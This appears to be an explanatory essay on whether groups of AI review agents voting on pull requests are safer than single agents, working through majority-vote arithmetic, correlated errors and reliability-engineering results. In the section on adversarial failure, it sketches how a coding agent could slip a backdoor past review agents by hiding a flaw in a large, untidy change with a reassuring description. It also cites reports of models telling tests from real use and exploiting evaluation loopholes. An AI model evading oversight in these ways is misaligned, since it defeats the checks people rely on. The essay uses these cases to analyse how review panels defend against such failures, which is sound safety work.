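# Random, systematic and adversarial failure in organisations of unsafe AI agents

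## What it means for an organisation of unsafe agents to beat its parts

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions or gives verdicts on its own within a task. Most current agents combine a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more text) with software that lets the model read files, search the web or run code. Companies increasingly use several agents together, with one planning the work, others doing parts of it and another checking the result. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists research tools, software engineering, data analytics and customer service as fields where this already happens. All of these agents sometimes make errors, and some of those errors do harm. Whether a group of agents can be safer than its members, when no member is safe, depends largely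 on how the members fail.

The question arises in code review, where other developers check a proposed change to a program, called a pull request, for defects before it enters the main body of code. AI systems now produce large amounts of code, which is why developers began to build review agents, according to *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026). *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) lists three such tools in industrial use: Qodo PR Agent, CodeRabbit and GitHub Copilot code review. A firm that has five review agents vote on every pull request is running a small organisation, and can reasonably ask how much better the five review code together than one would alone.

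### Agents, organisations and threat models

An agent is unsafe if it has a non-negligible chance of a harmful act or verdict, whatever the cause. A reviewer that overlooks one security hole in ten is unsafe, and so is one that approves security holes on purpose. What counts as non-negligible depends on the stakes.

An organisation is several agents that produce one result together under rules for voting, reviewing or dividing work. Shen and colleagues use "AI Organization" more narrowly, for agents that take different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal. Their definition excludes, for example, five reviewers who vote without communicating. This section includes such groups because voting without communication is the simplest form of organisation, and one can add roles and communication to it later.

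A judgement is one agent's verdict, and a decision is the organisation's verdict. An organisation can do better than its agents only because the two can differ. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, treats a system as a set of components, each itself a system, and points out that many errors inside a system never reach the outside. In a vote of five, one wrong judgement is such an error if enough of the others are right. Engineers call it redundancy when several agents do or check the same work, so that one error need not decide the result. Redundancy protects less well when two or more agents fail on the same case, which is called a coincident failure.

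No organisation is safe against everything, so a claim of safety has to list what the organisation is safe against. Avižienis and colleagues build this into their idea of a specification, which gives the acceptable frequency and severity of failures "for specified classes of faults and a given use environment". For AI agents, the corresponding list is the threat model, which states the assumptions made about how agents may fail, how many fail together and what they know. What they know can matter a great deal, because a reviewer on a panel of five has a much better chance of getting a bad change approved if it knows how the other four will vote. The same five reviewers can therefore be safe under one threat model and unsafe under another.

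### Three tests for a group

"Safer than its parts" could mean at least three things:

- Safer than the average member: the organisation does less harm than its members do on average when each works alone.
- Safer than the best member: it does less harm than its safest member working alone.
- Safer than one agent with the same computing budget: it does less harm than a single agent that gets to spend everything the group spends.

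A group can be safer than its average member but less safe than its best member. Suppose three reviewers each check the same 100 harmful changes, and a change goes through if at least two of them approve it. Reviewer A approves 2 of the 100. Reviewers B and C approve 20 each, including 10 that they both approve. If neither B nor C approves the 2 that A approves, the vote lets through the 10 that B and C both approve, all of which A rejected. The average member approves 14, so the group is safer than its average member, but A alone would have let through only 2.

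This happens with real models too. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms from organisational psychology. A team shows weak synergy if it beats its average member, and strong synergy if it matches or beats its best one. In the experiments, teams of four language models answered questions alone, discussed them for four rounds and then voted. On 100 mathematics problems from MATH-500, the four members scored 73.5%, 59.5%, 37.5% and 33.5% alone, an average of 51.0%. The team scored 63.0%, which was 12 points above its average member but 10.5 points below its best. On the other four question sets, the team also scored between its average member and its best, but it trailed the best by only half a point to two points, which is too small a gap to rely on with 100 questions.

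Which of these tests is right depends partly on whether anybody knows who the best member is. Pappu and colleagues also ran the MATH-500 team with a tip about which member was the most expert on each problem, and the team then reached 75.0%. The tip was based on how the models had actually done on that problem, which a team in ordinary use wouldn't know. If nobody can identify reviewer A in advance, the realistic alternative to the group is a member picked at random, so beating the average is useful. If all the members are copies of one model with the same instructions, the average and the best differ only by luck.

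Those figures all measure accuracy, and safety may not behave the same way. Shen and colleagues measured something closer to safety. They gave the same business tasks to a single agent and to an organisation whose members all ran on the same model, then scored the results for business value and for adherence to the published principles behind the model's training. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations scored higher than the single agent on business value but lower on adherence. On the consulting tasks, the single agent led by 2.92 points on a seven-point ethics scale, or by 2.27 points excluding cases where an agent refused the task. On ethics, then, the organisation did worse than its parts by any of the tests. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, however, the gap nearly closed in two of the three settings, and the GPT models mostly showed no gap.

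The equal-budget test is the least familiar and perhaps the most often neglected. A group of K agents that talks for T rounds makes roughly K × T calls to a model, where a single agent makes one. If the group does better, the cause may be teamwork or just the extra computing. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) separates the two with figures from a debate experiment by Choi and colleagues. Averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a question set, one run of one model was right 67.0% of the time, five agents that debated were right 71.5%, and a majority vote over five separate answers, with no debate, was right 74.7%. The vote also used less computing than the debate, since it counted the answers the debaters gave before they started talking, so the debaters' gain over a single run is not evidence that debate helped.

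The same pattern holds fairly widely in the nine published studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where the group had beaten a single pass, the group's advantage disappeared once the single model could answer repeatedly. On average, the groups were 4.2 percentage points less accurate than repeated or budget-matched baselines, with lower average accuracy in eight studies and higher in one. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that single agents matched or beat groups on questions that require chaining several facts when both used equal amounts of reasoning text.

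If every agent reads the same material, their messages can't add any information about the right answer. Discussion is then one way to use computing on that material, and not obviously the best. The mathematical result is about an ideal reader. Real models do improve with more computing, so whether debate or repetition makes better use of it has to be tested. The argument doesn't apply when agents hold different evidence, and it is weaker when a single agent handles a long text badly.

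Five copies of an agent voting on an answer can't beat a single copy with the same total budget, because the single copy can answer five times and keep the most common answer, which is almost the same procedure. To beat that agent, an organisation needs something that repetition can't supply, such as different models, different evidence or a useful division of roles.

### What settles where the errors fall

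To predict how an organisation of agents will perform, we need to know which cases they fail on as well as how often they fail. Those cases may be determined by independent chance in each judgement, by a cause the agents share, or by someone's intent.

In a random failure, chance determines whether the error occurs, separately for each judgement. Language models choose their words partly at random, and an agent that reads files and runs searches makes a long series of such choices. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) lists the resulting instability between runs as one of two main weaknesses of current review agents. An agent may flag a bug in one run and miss it in the next, even though the code hasn't changed. The term "random failure" comes from reliability engineering, where it mostly concerned worn-out hardware, but the definition in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, also covers human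 slips from tiredness or inattention. Nobody can predict a single random failure with certainty, though the rate may be quite predictable.

A systematic failure is an unintended failure that recurs on the same cases across agents because of a shared cause. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, quote the definition in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical control systems, as a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". The fault can go unnoticed for years, and until someone corrects it, it produces a failure every time the triggering condition occurs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports cases in which review agents trusted a misleading description of a pull request. If five reviewers all have this habit, a description that wrongly calls a change harmless will mislead all five. Engineers call this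 a common-cause failure, and Lundteigen and Rausand single it out because it can undo the effect of redundancy.

The standard's category is somewhat broader than the one used here because it also includes faults peculiar to a single unit. For an organisation, the harm comes from reviewers sharing a fault. If only one reviewer of five has a blind spot, that reviewer will keep making the same mistake, but the other four can outvote it much as they can outvote a slip. The category used here still applies when misleading descriptions turn up at random, as they may, because chance decides only when the trigger arrives, and the reviewers then go wrong together.

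An adversarial failure is an error that an agent or an attacker places to serve an aim, taking account of the checks. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Decomposition*, a web guide to the risks of handing tasks to AI systems, contrasts an agent deploying buggy code with one deploying subtly malicious code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* found that review agents do worse on larger and more mixed pull requests, and that even the best model ran the code in only 9.7% of its turns. A coding agent that knew this and wanted to get a backdoor past review would put a flaw that shows only when the code runs into a big, untidy change, and attach a reassuring description. The reviewers might miss the same flaw if the agent had written that description by mistake, but the failure is adversarial because the agent chose where to put the flaw.

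The scenario is made up, but real models do behave in ways that depend on the checks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This does not show that they have a harmful aim, but it does show one of the abilities that an adversarial failure requires.

A single error rate can't distinguish random, systematic and adversarial failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about individual agents and proposes a more informative measure. Each task is run many times, p is the share of runs that succeed, and the score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. Two reviewers that are both right 90% of the time can score differently. If one always fails on the same tenth of the tasks and succeeds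 on the rest, p is 0 or 1 on every task and it scores 1. If the other has a 10% chance of failing on each run of any task, p is about 0.9 throughout and it scores about 0.64. Repeated runs can therefore expose a fixed blind spot in one agent, but finding out whether other agents share it requires comparing their errors case by case. Neither check reveals an agent's aim, since an agent that takes account of the checks may behave well whenever it recognises one. The paper leaves adversarial attacks out of its scope.

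### The dispute, and an example to count with

Some researchers hold that institutions make unreliable members reliable. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, bases this argument on the audits and separated duties of human institutions, and Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, propose running fallible agents like a company, with strict roles and opposing incentives. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) takes a related view of small groups of agents with a clear power structure. Others hold that this works only for accidents. The Delegation Risk Framework separates accidents from defection, where a system in effect pursues something other than its principal's interests. It recommends testing and redundancy for accidents, and capability limits, architectural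 constraints and human oversight for defection, though it grants that redundancy helps somewhat with both. The main question is whether a structure that catches mistakes also catches a member who knows the structure. Neither position, as stated here, distinguishes random accidents from systematic ones, and it's far from clear that an organisation copes equally well with the two.

Suppose five reviewers each judge the same 1,000 pull requests, yes or no, and the majority decides. If 10% of their 5,000 judgements are wrong, they make about 500 errors. If those errors are split evenly, any one reviewer working alone would get about 100 of the 1,000 decisions wrong, so the majority has to get fewer than 100 wrong to beat either the average member or the best one. (For the equal-budget test, the comparison is with one reviewer that goes over each pull request five times.) Wrong here covers both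 blocking a good change and letting a bad one in. Under IEC 61508, the first would be a safe failure and the second a dangerous one, and a real firm would weight them very differently.

A decision is wrong when at least three of its five judgements are wrong. The number of wrong decisions among the 1,000 therefore depends on how the 500 wrong judgements are spread across the pull requests, and so on whether they arise by chance, from a shared cause or on purpose.

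## Random failure: why independent errors cancel in a vote

Suppose that each judgement by the five reviewers has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that the errors show failure independence, meaning that one reviewer's error on a pull request doesn't change the chance that another errs on it. Most of the 500 or so wrong judgements then fall on pull requests that the other four reviewers judge correctly.

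### The majority-vote formula

Take three reviewers first, and let p be the chance that a judgement is wrong. The majority is wrong if two reviewers err or if all three do. Any particular pair errs while the remaining reviewer is right with probability p²(1 − p), and there are three pairs. All three err with probability p³. The chance of a wrong decision is therefore

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³,

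which is 2.8% when p is 10%. With five reviewers, it takes three, four or five errors to make the majority wrong, and the chance is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to pick three and four reviewers out of five. At p = 10%, the terms are 0.81%, 0.045% and 0.001%, which add up to about 0.86%. For any odd number n of reviewers, the total is the sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k reviewers out of n.

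On 1,000 pull requests, then, the five reviewers get about 9 decisions wrong on average, where one reviewer alone would get 100 wrong. The 500 wrong judgements fall like this:

| Wrong judgements on one pull request | Number of pull requests | Wrong judgements they account for | Majority decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 590 | 0 | right |
| 1 | 328 | 328 | right |
| 2 | 73 | 146 | right |
| 3 or more | 9 | 26 | wrong |

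The vote overrules 474 of the 500, so the group easily beats both its average member and its best member. But it only matches a single agent with the same budget, which would also get about 9 wrong.

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result, his jury theorem, in 1785. It applies to a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, whose members err independently and are each right more than half the time. According to the survey *Jury theorems*, a larger group of this kind is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. If each reviewer errs 10% of the time, seven reviewers would get about 3 of the 1,000 decisions wrong, and nine would get about 1 wrong.

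Voting reduces errors only if p is below one half. At exactly one half, a vote of any size is a coin toss. Above one half, adding independent reviewers makes the vote worse, because the majority tends to agree on the wrong answer. If each reviewer is wrong 60% of the time, three of them reach a wrong decision 65% of the time, five reach one 68% of the time, and 101 reach one about 98% of the time. Just below one half, voting helps only slightly, and five reviewers with 45% error still decide wrongly 41% of the time. Voting helps most when the agents are already accurate. Five reviewers with 1% error decide wrongly about once in 100,000 cases, a thousandfold improvement over a single reviewer.

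### When the voter also fails

The formula assumes an error-free vote count. The mathematician John von Neumann dropped that assumption in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, five lectures he gave in January 1952. He asked how reliable a machine can be if every part sometimes misfires, including the parts that check other parts. One of his basic parts, the majority organ, takes three yes/no inputs and outputs the majority value, but with probability e it outputs the opposite.

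Suppose each input is wrong with probability a, independently of the others. By the three-reviewer formula, most of the inputs are wrong with probability 3a² − 2a³. The output is wrong if the organ works and most inputs are wrong, or if the organ misfires and most inputs are right. Adding the two probabilities gives

(1 − e)(3a² − 2a³) + e(1 − 3a² + 2a³) = e + (1 − 2e)(3a² − 2a³).

The lone e in this result sets a minimum error rate, because the last organ can always misfire. If the organ errs 1% of the time and each input is wrong 10% of the time, the output is wrong 3.7% of the time. Building three independent copies and voting on their outputs reduces the error to 1.4%, and further rounds bring it to 1.06% and then 1.03%, where it stays. Von Neumann avoided this limit by carrying each message on a large bundle of lines and never reducing it to a single one. That doesn't help a firm much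 at the end of a review, when it has to make a single decision on whether to merge the change.

If e reaches 1/6, repeated voting stops helping altogether. To see why, let d be the distance between the inputs' error rate and a coin toss, so that a = ½ − d. Substituting this into the formula for three perfect votes gives

3a² − 2a³ = ½ − (1.5d − 2d³).

When d is small, a perfect vote multiplies the inputs' advantage over a coin toss by almost 1.5. An organ with error e then multiplies the result by 1 − 2e. The advantage can grow only if 1.5 × (1 − 2e) is greater than 1, which requires e to be below 1/6. At 1/6 or above, every round of voting loses some of the advantage, however good the inputs are, and the output drifts towards a coin toss. Even well below that limit, voting gains little. Von Neumann calculated that with e at 8%, the error settles at about 10%.

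The 1/6 limit applies to preserving a single yes or no. To carry out a whole computation, von Neumann's construction needed an error below 0.73% per organ, and it roughly tripled the number of organs with every extra layer, which he called impractical. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) credits Hajek and Weller with proving in 1991 that 1/6 is the exact limit for reliable computation in tree-shaped circuits of three-input parts. The paper extends the proof to any odd number of inputs, and its formula gives a limit of about 23% for five inputs.

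All of these results assume that errors are independent. Von Neumann said that he had chosen the simpler assumption, and that malfunctions which depend on each other would be "a good deal more realistic".

### Errors in a sequence

An agent that writes a program or reconciles a set of accounts takes many steps, and one early error may spoil everything after it. If each step has a 1% chance of error, the chance of completing 100 steps without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the agent fails about 63% of the time.

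If three agents vote on every step, the error per step drops from 1% to 0.03%, and the chance of failing somewhere in the 100 steps drops to about 3%. With five agents, that chance is about 0.1%.

The agents have to vote at every step. If three agents each work through all 100 steps alone and vote only on the final result, each has a 63% chance of being wrong, which violates Condorcet's condition. In a yes/no task, the majority would then be wrong about 70% of the time, which is worse than using a single agent.

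Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, found the same thing with computer hardware. They considered a computer with a 37% chance of completing its mission without a fault. By their formula, three such computers with a single vote at the end would succeed only 31% of the time. Splitting the computer into 60 modules, with three copies of each and a vote after each module, raises the figure to 95%. Finer splitting helps only up to a point, because it requires more voters and the voters fail too. With voting circuits that work 99.9% of the time, the best design has about 1,000 modules and succeeds 98.8% of the time.

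### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. It introduces a system called MAKER and tests it on the Towers of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier tests by other researchers, leading models that attempted the whole puzzle at once did well with up to five or six disks and failed completely with more.

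MAKER splits the task as finely as possible, giving each agent a single move. The agent receives the position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which go to the next agent. All the agents ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small and cheap model.

For each move, MAKER keeps asking for answers until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. The chance that a wrong answer wins is easy to work out if the right answer has only one rival. Take any series of votes that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The result is a series that ends with the right answer k ahead. Since the original contains k more wrong votes than right ones, it is less likely than its mirror image by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. The wrong answer therefore wins with probability

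1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

This rule also needs fewer judgements than a vote of fixed size to reach the same accuracy. If reviewers err 10% of the time and the required lead is three, about 1.4 of the 1,000 decisions would be wrong, against 9 for the panel of five. The average pull request would need only 3.7 judgements, because reviewers cast extra votes only when they disagree.

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three. The error rate was around 1 in 1,000 for answers of normal length, so agents working without a vote would have made about 1,000 errors over the whole task. In theory, a lead of three cuts the error rate to roughly one per billion steps. The system also threw out any answer that was badly formatted or ran past 750 tokens (word fragments), since rambling agents had usually got confused. Past about 700 tokens, the error rate rose to around 10%.

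MAKER got every move right. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical study, carefully describes this as "zero observed errors". One flawless run of a million steps is compatible with a true error rate of up to about three per million, so the one-in-a-billion figure is still only a calculation.

Even in this experiment, the errors weren't fully independent. Meyerson and colleagues tested for independence before the main run by putting the same 10,000 steps to the model twice, and no step went wrong both times. At an error rate near 1 in 1,000, each pass would contain only ten or twenty errors, so this result rules out a model that always fails on the same steps, but not one that is prone to fail on a few of them. The main run did turn up such steps. Before the filter removed suspect answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two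 that independence predicts. One step needed 18 rounds of sampling, for no apparent reason. The filter and the three-vote lead were enough to deal with these steps.

The task also suited the method unusually well. The prompt gave the agents a strategy. Each move has exactly one right answer, a program can compare answers letter by letter, and the current position holds everything the next agent needs. The researchers knew the solution, so they could measure the error rate in advance. Most importantly, the steps are about equally hard.

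That last property matters a great deal. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tried the same kind of voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n pieces have to swap places on a line. It takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is under 200 for n = 13. With one move per call and a required lead of three votes, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs at n = 11, 16% at n = 12 and none at n = 13. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the same model's error rate never went above 8% on any step. In Checkers Jumping it was close to zero on most steps but above one half on a few, and on those few steps more votes made the wrong move more likely to win. Having the model work out eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed raised success at n = 13 to 76%.

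An average error rate can hide this problem. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 pull requests are tricky, and each reviewer gets them wrong 60% of the time, while the error rate on the other 950 is 7.4%. Overall, 10% of judgements are still wrong, and the errors are still independent. But the panel of five now gets about 38 decisions wrong instead of 9. A panel of 101 would get about 49 wrong, nearly all of them tricky cases, so by that size extra reviewers do harm. Von Neumann remarked that a part that is wrong more than half the time is a good part for the opposite job, but the firm can't reverse the panel's decisions on the tricky pull requests unless it knows which 50 they are.

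### Reliability by assumption

The researchers observed MAKER's success by checking a million moves against a known solution. The figures that Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) give in *The Six Sigma Agent* are of a different kind. Their system, from the company Lyzr, splits office tasks such as checking invoices into small actions, has several models do each action, and takes the majority answer. They report that if each agent errs 5% of the time, using five agents cuts the error rate to 0.11%, and using up to 13 when the vote is uncertain cuts it to 3.4 per million. This matches the Six Sigma manufacturing standard, which allows at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities, and they call it a 14,700-fold improvement over the original 5%.

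These gains depend on the agents' errors being independent. The paper makes this its first assumption and justifies it by the use of different random seeds and sampling temperatures. According to an appendix, the defect rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", which is the majority-vote formula above, so they are what the system would achieve if the assumption held. The arithmetic is also off. For 13 agents with 5% error, the formula gives about 1 defect per million, while the paper's figure of 3.4 is the standard's target.

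Patel and colleagues also model correlated errors. They assume that the agents are all right or all wrong together in a share ρ of cases, and err independently in the rest. The system's error is then (1 − ρ) times the independent figure plus ρ × p. They put ρ at about 0.08 for agents from different model families. With p at 5%, the system's error is 0.4%, or about 4,000 defects per million. That would still be a twelvefold improvement on a single agent, but it is more than a thousand times worse than the headline figure.

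Patel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the design can tolerate a correlation of up to about 0.99. This can't be right, because at 0.99 the same formula gives an error of almost 5%, no better than one agent. Solving the formula correctly for 13 agents gives a maximum correlation of about 0.00005. They do acknowledge that voting cannot correct errors all the agents share.

### What the reviewers' firm would have to check

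A firm that wants to rely on the figure of 9 wrong decisions can test for independence by counting how often two reviewers are both wrong. If their errors are independent and each has a 10% error rate, both should be wrong on about 10 of the 1,000 pull requests. That number rises to about 17 at a correlation of 0.08, and to about 48 at 0.42, the correlation Patel and colleagues give for their agents before they varied the temperature. To run this test, the firm needs a set of pull requests for which it already knows the right answer. The set should include hard ones, because the error rate has to be below one half on those as well.

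The condition is a little looser when there are more than two possible answers. Meyerson and colleagues say informally that the right answer has to be likely and that no wrong answer can be more likely. Reviewers asked to name the faulty line in a program could each be right only 40% of the time and still form a reliable panel, if their wrong answers are scattered over many lines.

Voting also requires a way to tell which answers agree. "Approve" and "reject" are easy to count, and MAKER counted only identical moves as agreeing. Two written reports of the same bug will rarely match word for word, so Patel and colleagues' system groups answers by similar meaning, which adds another step that can go wrong. If a question has many acceptable answers, there may be no majority.

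Finally, the firm has to consider how the votes are counted. A few lines of ordinary code can count five yes/no votes with practically no error. Some systems instead have a language model read the agents' answers and pick one, as Patel and colleagues' system does within the winning group. That model is then the last organ in von Neumann's sense. If it reversed the panel's majority one time in ten, about 107 of the 1,000 decisions would be wrong, which is more than a single reviewer would get wrong.

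## Systematic failure: why shared errors survive a vote

Suppose the firm runs the test for independence and finds that two of its reviewers are both wrong on 38 of the 1,000 pull requests, when independent errors would give about 10. The two never communicate, and each makes its own random choices. Software engineers had the same problem in the 1980s, when they had separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote on each output, hoping that the teams would make different mistakes. In a well-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

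### Cases that differ in difficulty

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why working separately doesn't make failures independent. It considers the population of all programs that teams might write for the same job. Each input x has a difficulty t(x), the share of those programs that fail on it. For the firm, x is a pull request, and t(x) is the chance that a randomly drawn reviewer misjudges it.

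Draw two reviewers separately and give them the same pull request. They are both wrong with probability t(x) × t(x), so on that pull request their errors are independent. Averaging over all pull requests, with E for the average, gives

chance that both are wrong = E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t).

The first term is the square of the average error rate, which is how often two reviewers would both fail if their errors were independent. The second is the variance of t, which measures how much the difficulty varies between pull requests. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all pull requests are equally hard. Even reviewers that work in isolation will therefore fail together more often than the first term alone implies whenever some pull requests are harder than others.

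Errors can be independent in each case and still be dependent overall. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected from independent coins, because tails on the first coin makes the 60% condition more likely. Littlewood (1996) gives the example of a pair of emergency cooling pumps in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail as well.

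When programs tend to fail on the same inputs, joint failures can be much more common than they would be if the programs failed independently. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example in which no program ever fails on 99% of inputs, and a randomly chosen program's probability of failing on the remaining 1% ranges from 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the input. Overall, a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on about 3 inputs in 100,000, but they fail together on 370. Once the first program has failed, the second has a 64% chance of failing too.

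A low error rate doesn't protect a vote from shared errors either. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. If failures were independent, a vote of five programs would cut failures more than 100,000-fold. In their model, it cuts them only about a hundredfold, and getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, where five would be enough under independence. They had no data on how difficulty varies between inputs, so they chose a distribution that seemed reasonable to them.

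### One error rate, three panels

Very different distributions of difficulty could produce the reviewers' 10% error rate. The table gives the average number of wrong decisions among the 1,000 for three such distributions.

| Number of reviewers | t = 0.1 on every pull request | t = 1 on 100, and 0 on the other 900 | t = 0.6 on 100, and about 0.044 on the other 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
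| 3 | 28 | 100 | 70 |
| 5 | 9 | 100 | 69 |
| 7 | 3 | 100 | 71 |
| 21 | 0 | 100 | 83 |
| 101 | 0 | 100 | 98 |

When all pull requests are equally difficult, voting works as Condorcet said it would. If every reviewer fails on the same 100 pull requests, the vote fails on them too, and the firm gains nothing by paying for more than one reviewer.

The last column is probably the most realistic. The error rate falls from 10.0% to 7.0% and 6.9%, then rises, because larger panels do worse on the hard pull requests, as they did on the 50 tricky ones earlier. A lone reviewer gets about 60 of the hard pull requests and 40 of the easy ones wrong. With five reviewers, the vote gets fewer than one easy pull request wrong, but 68 hard ones. Beyond that, adding reviewers prevents almost no more errors on the easy pull requests, and the total number of errors climbs towards 100.

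Eckhardt and Lee prove this in general. As a panel grows, its failure rate approaches the share of cases where t, the chance that a voter gets the case wrong, is above one half, plus half the share where t is exactly one half. If t is below one half on every case, adding voters never raises the failure rate. Otherwise, the failure rate may be lowest at a certain panel size, which was seven in one of their examples, or even the smallest panel may do worse than a single voter. If t is 0.6 on 167 pull requests and zero on the rest, one reviewer still gets 100 wrong, but a majority vote of five gets 114 wrong. Eckhardt and Lee considered such a case highly unlikely for software.

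Majority voting can raise or lower a language model's accuracy. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found that taking the majority answer from more calls to a model helped on easy questions and hurt on hard ones, so overall accuracy often didn't move in one direction. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes the same pattern in a task close to code review. GPT-OSS-120B judged nine times whether coding work met each item on a checklist, and on 19.8% of the items it was wrong more often than right. For those items, a single judgement was right 10.5% of the time, a majority of five 4.4%, and a majority of nine never. The zero is true by definition, because the study sorted the items by the same nine runs. The 10.5% is more informative, because it means the model was wrong nearly nine times in ten on about a fifth of the items, and repeating the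 judgement won't correct an error that consistent.

### Reviewers who find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee draw all the programs from one population, so a hard input is hard for everyone. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let teams use different methods, each with its own difficulties. For two reviewers built by methods A and B, the chance that both are wrong becomes

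E[t_A × t_B] = E[t_A] × E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B).

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to struggle with the same cases, and negative if the cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two methods fail together less often than independent methods would. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pull requests, reviewer A always misjudges 100 that change database queries, and reviewer B always misjudges a different 100 that change the login system. They are never wrong on the same pull request, whereas two independent reviewers with the same error rates would both be wrong on about 10.

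Littlewood and colleagues suspect that this possibility may be little more than a mathematical curiosity, since nobody could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. A smaller benefit is more likely. Two methods will rarely have exactly the same difficulties, and even with a positive covariance, a mixed pair can't fail together more often than the worse of the two single-method pairs.

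That guarantee applies to pairs that fail only when both members fail, not to majority votes. Suppose reviewers A, B and C each misjudge 100 pull requests. A and B are both wrong on 50, B and C on another 50, and A and C on a third 50. The majority is then wrong on 150 pull requests, whereas three copies of A would be wrong on only 100. Littlewood and colleagues note that such examples exist for any majority vote, and Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix of methods in a vote of three. A firm that puts different models on its panel should therefore check where their errors overlap, since using different models doesn't guarantee fewer wrong votes.

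### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Engineers and statisticians often summarise shared error with the correlation r between two reviewers' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two always err on the same cases. When all reviewers come from one population with average error rate m, r equals Var(t) divided by m(1 − m). For the three panels in the table, r is 0, 1 and about 0.31.

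The share of a panel that errs varies from one pull request to the next. If v is the variance of one reviewer's error, this share has variance v/n for n independent reviewers, and v × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n for correlated ones. The correlated panel is therefore as variable as an independent panel with

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

members, which is its effective number of independent judges. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r and never passes it. With a correlation of 0.5, five reviewers are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand are worth slightly less than two. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, obtained limits of this kind for estimates with correlated errors, and called them "remarkably low". Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies the formula to language models, and values a panel of nine at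 about 2.2 independent judges.

The effective number is useful as a warning, but it doesn't predict the outcome of a vote. The formula equates a very large panel with r at 0.31 to 3.2 independent reviewers. But three independent reviewers would get 28 decisions wrong, while a very large panel of the kind in the table's last column gets nearly 100 wrong.

Two panels with the same correlation can also perform quite differently. In Patel and colleagues' all-or-nothing model of shared error, five reviewers with 10% error and a correlation of 0.31 would get about 37 decisions wrong, compared with 69 for the five in the table. Eckhardt and Lee objected to correlation coefficients for this reason and kept the full distribution of difficulty instead. The firm most needs to know how many pull requests have t above one half.

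### Where shared errors come from

Ambiguous instructions were the main source of shared faults in the early software experiments. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) identifies the specification that all the teams worked from as the major cause. In one German experiment, the specification accounted for 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the individual slips but few of the misunderstandings. Five review agents that share a prompt can also share a misunderstanding. If they are told to reject "risky" changes and the prompt doesn't specify whether a new software dependency counts, all five may well approve it.

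Ambiguous requirements don't always lead everyone to the same mistake, though. In a project with teams in England, Norway and Finland, all the remaining faults came from gaps and ambiguities in the requirements, but five of them appeared in only one program and two appeared in two programs.

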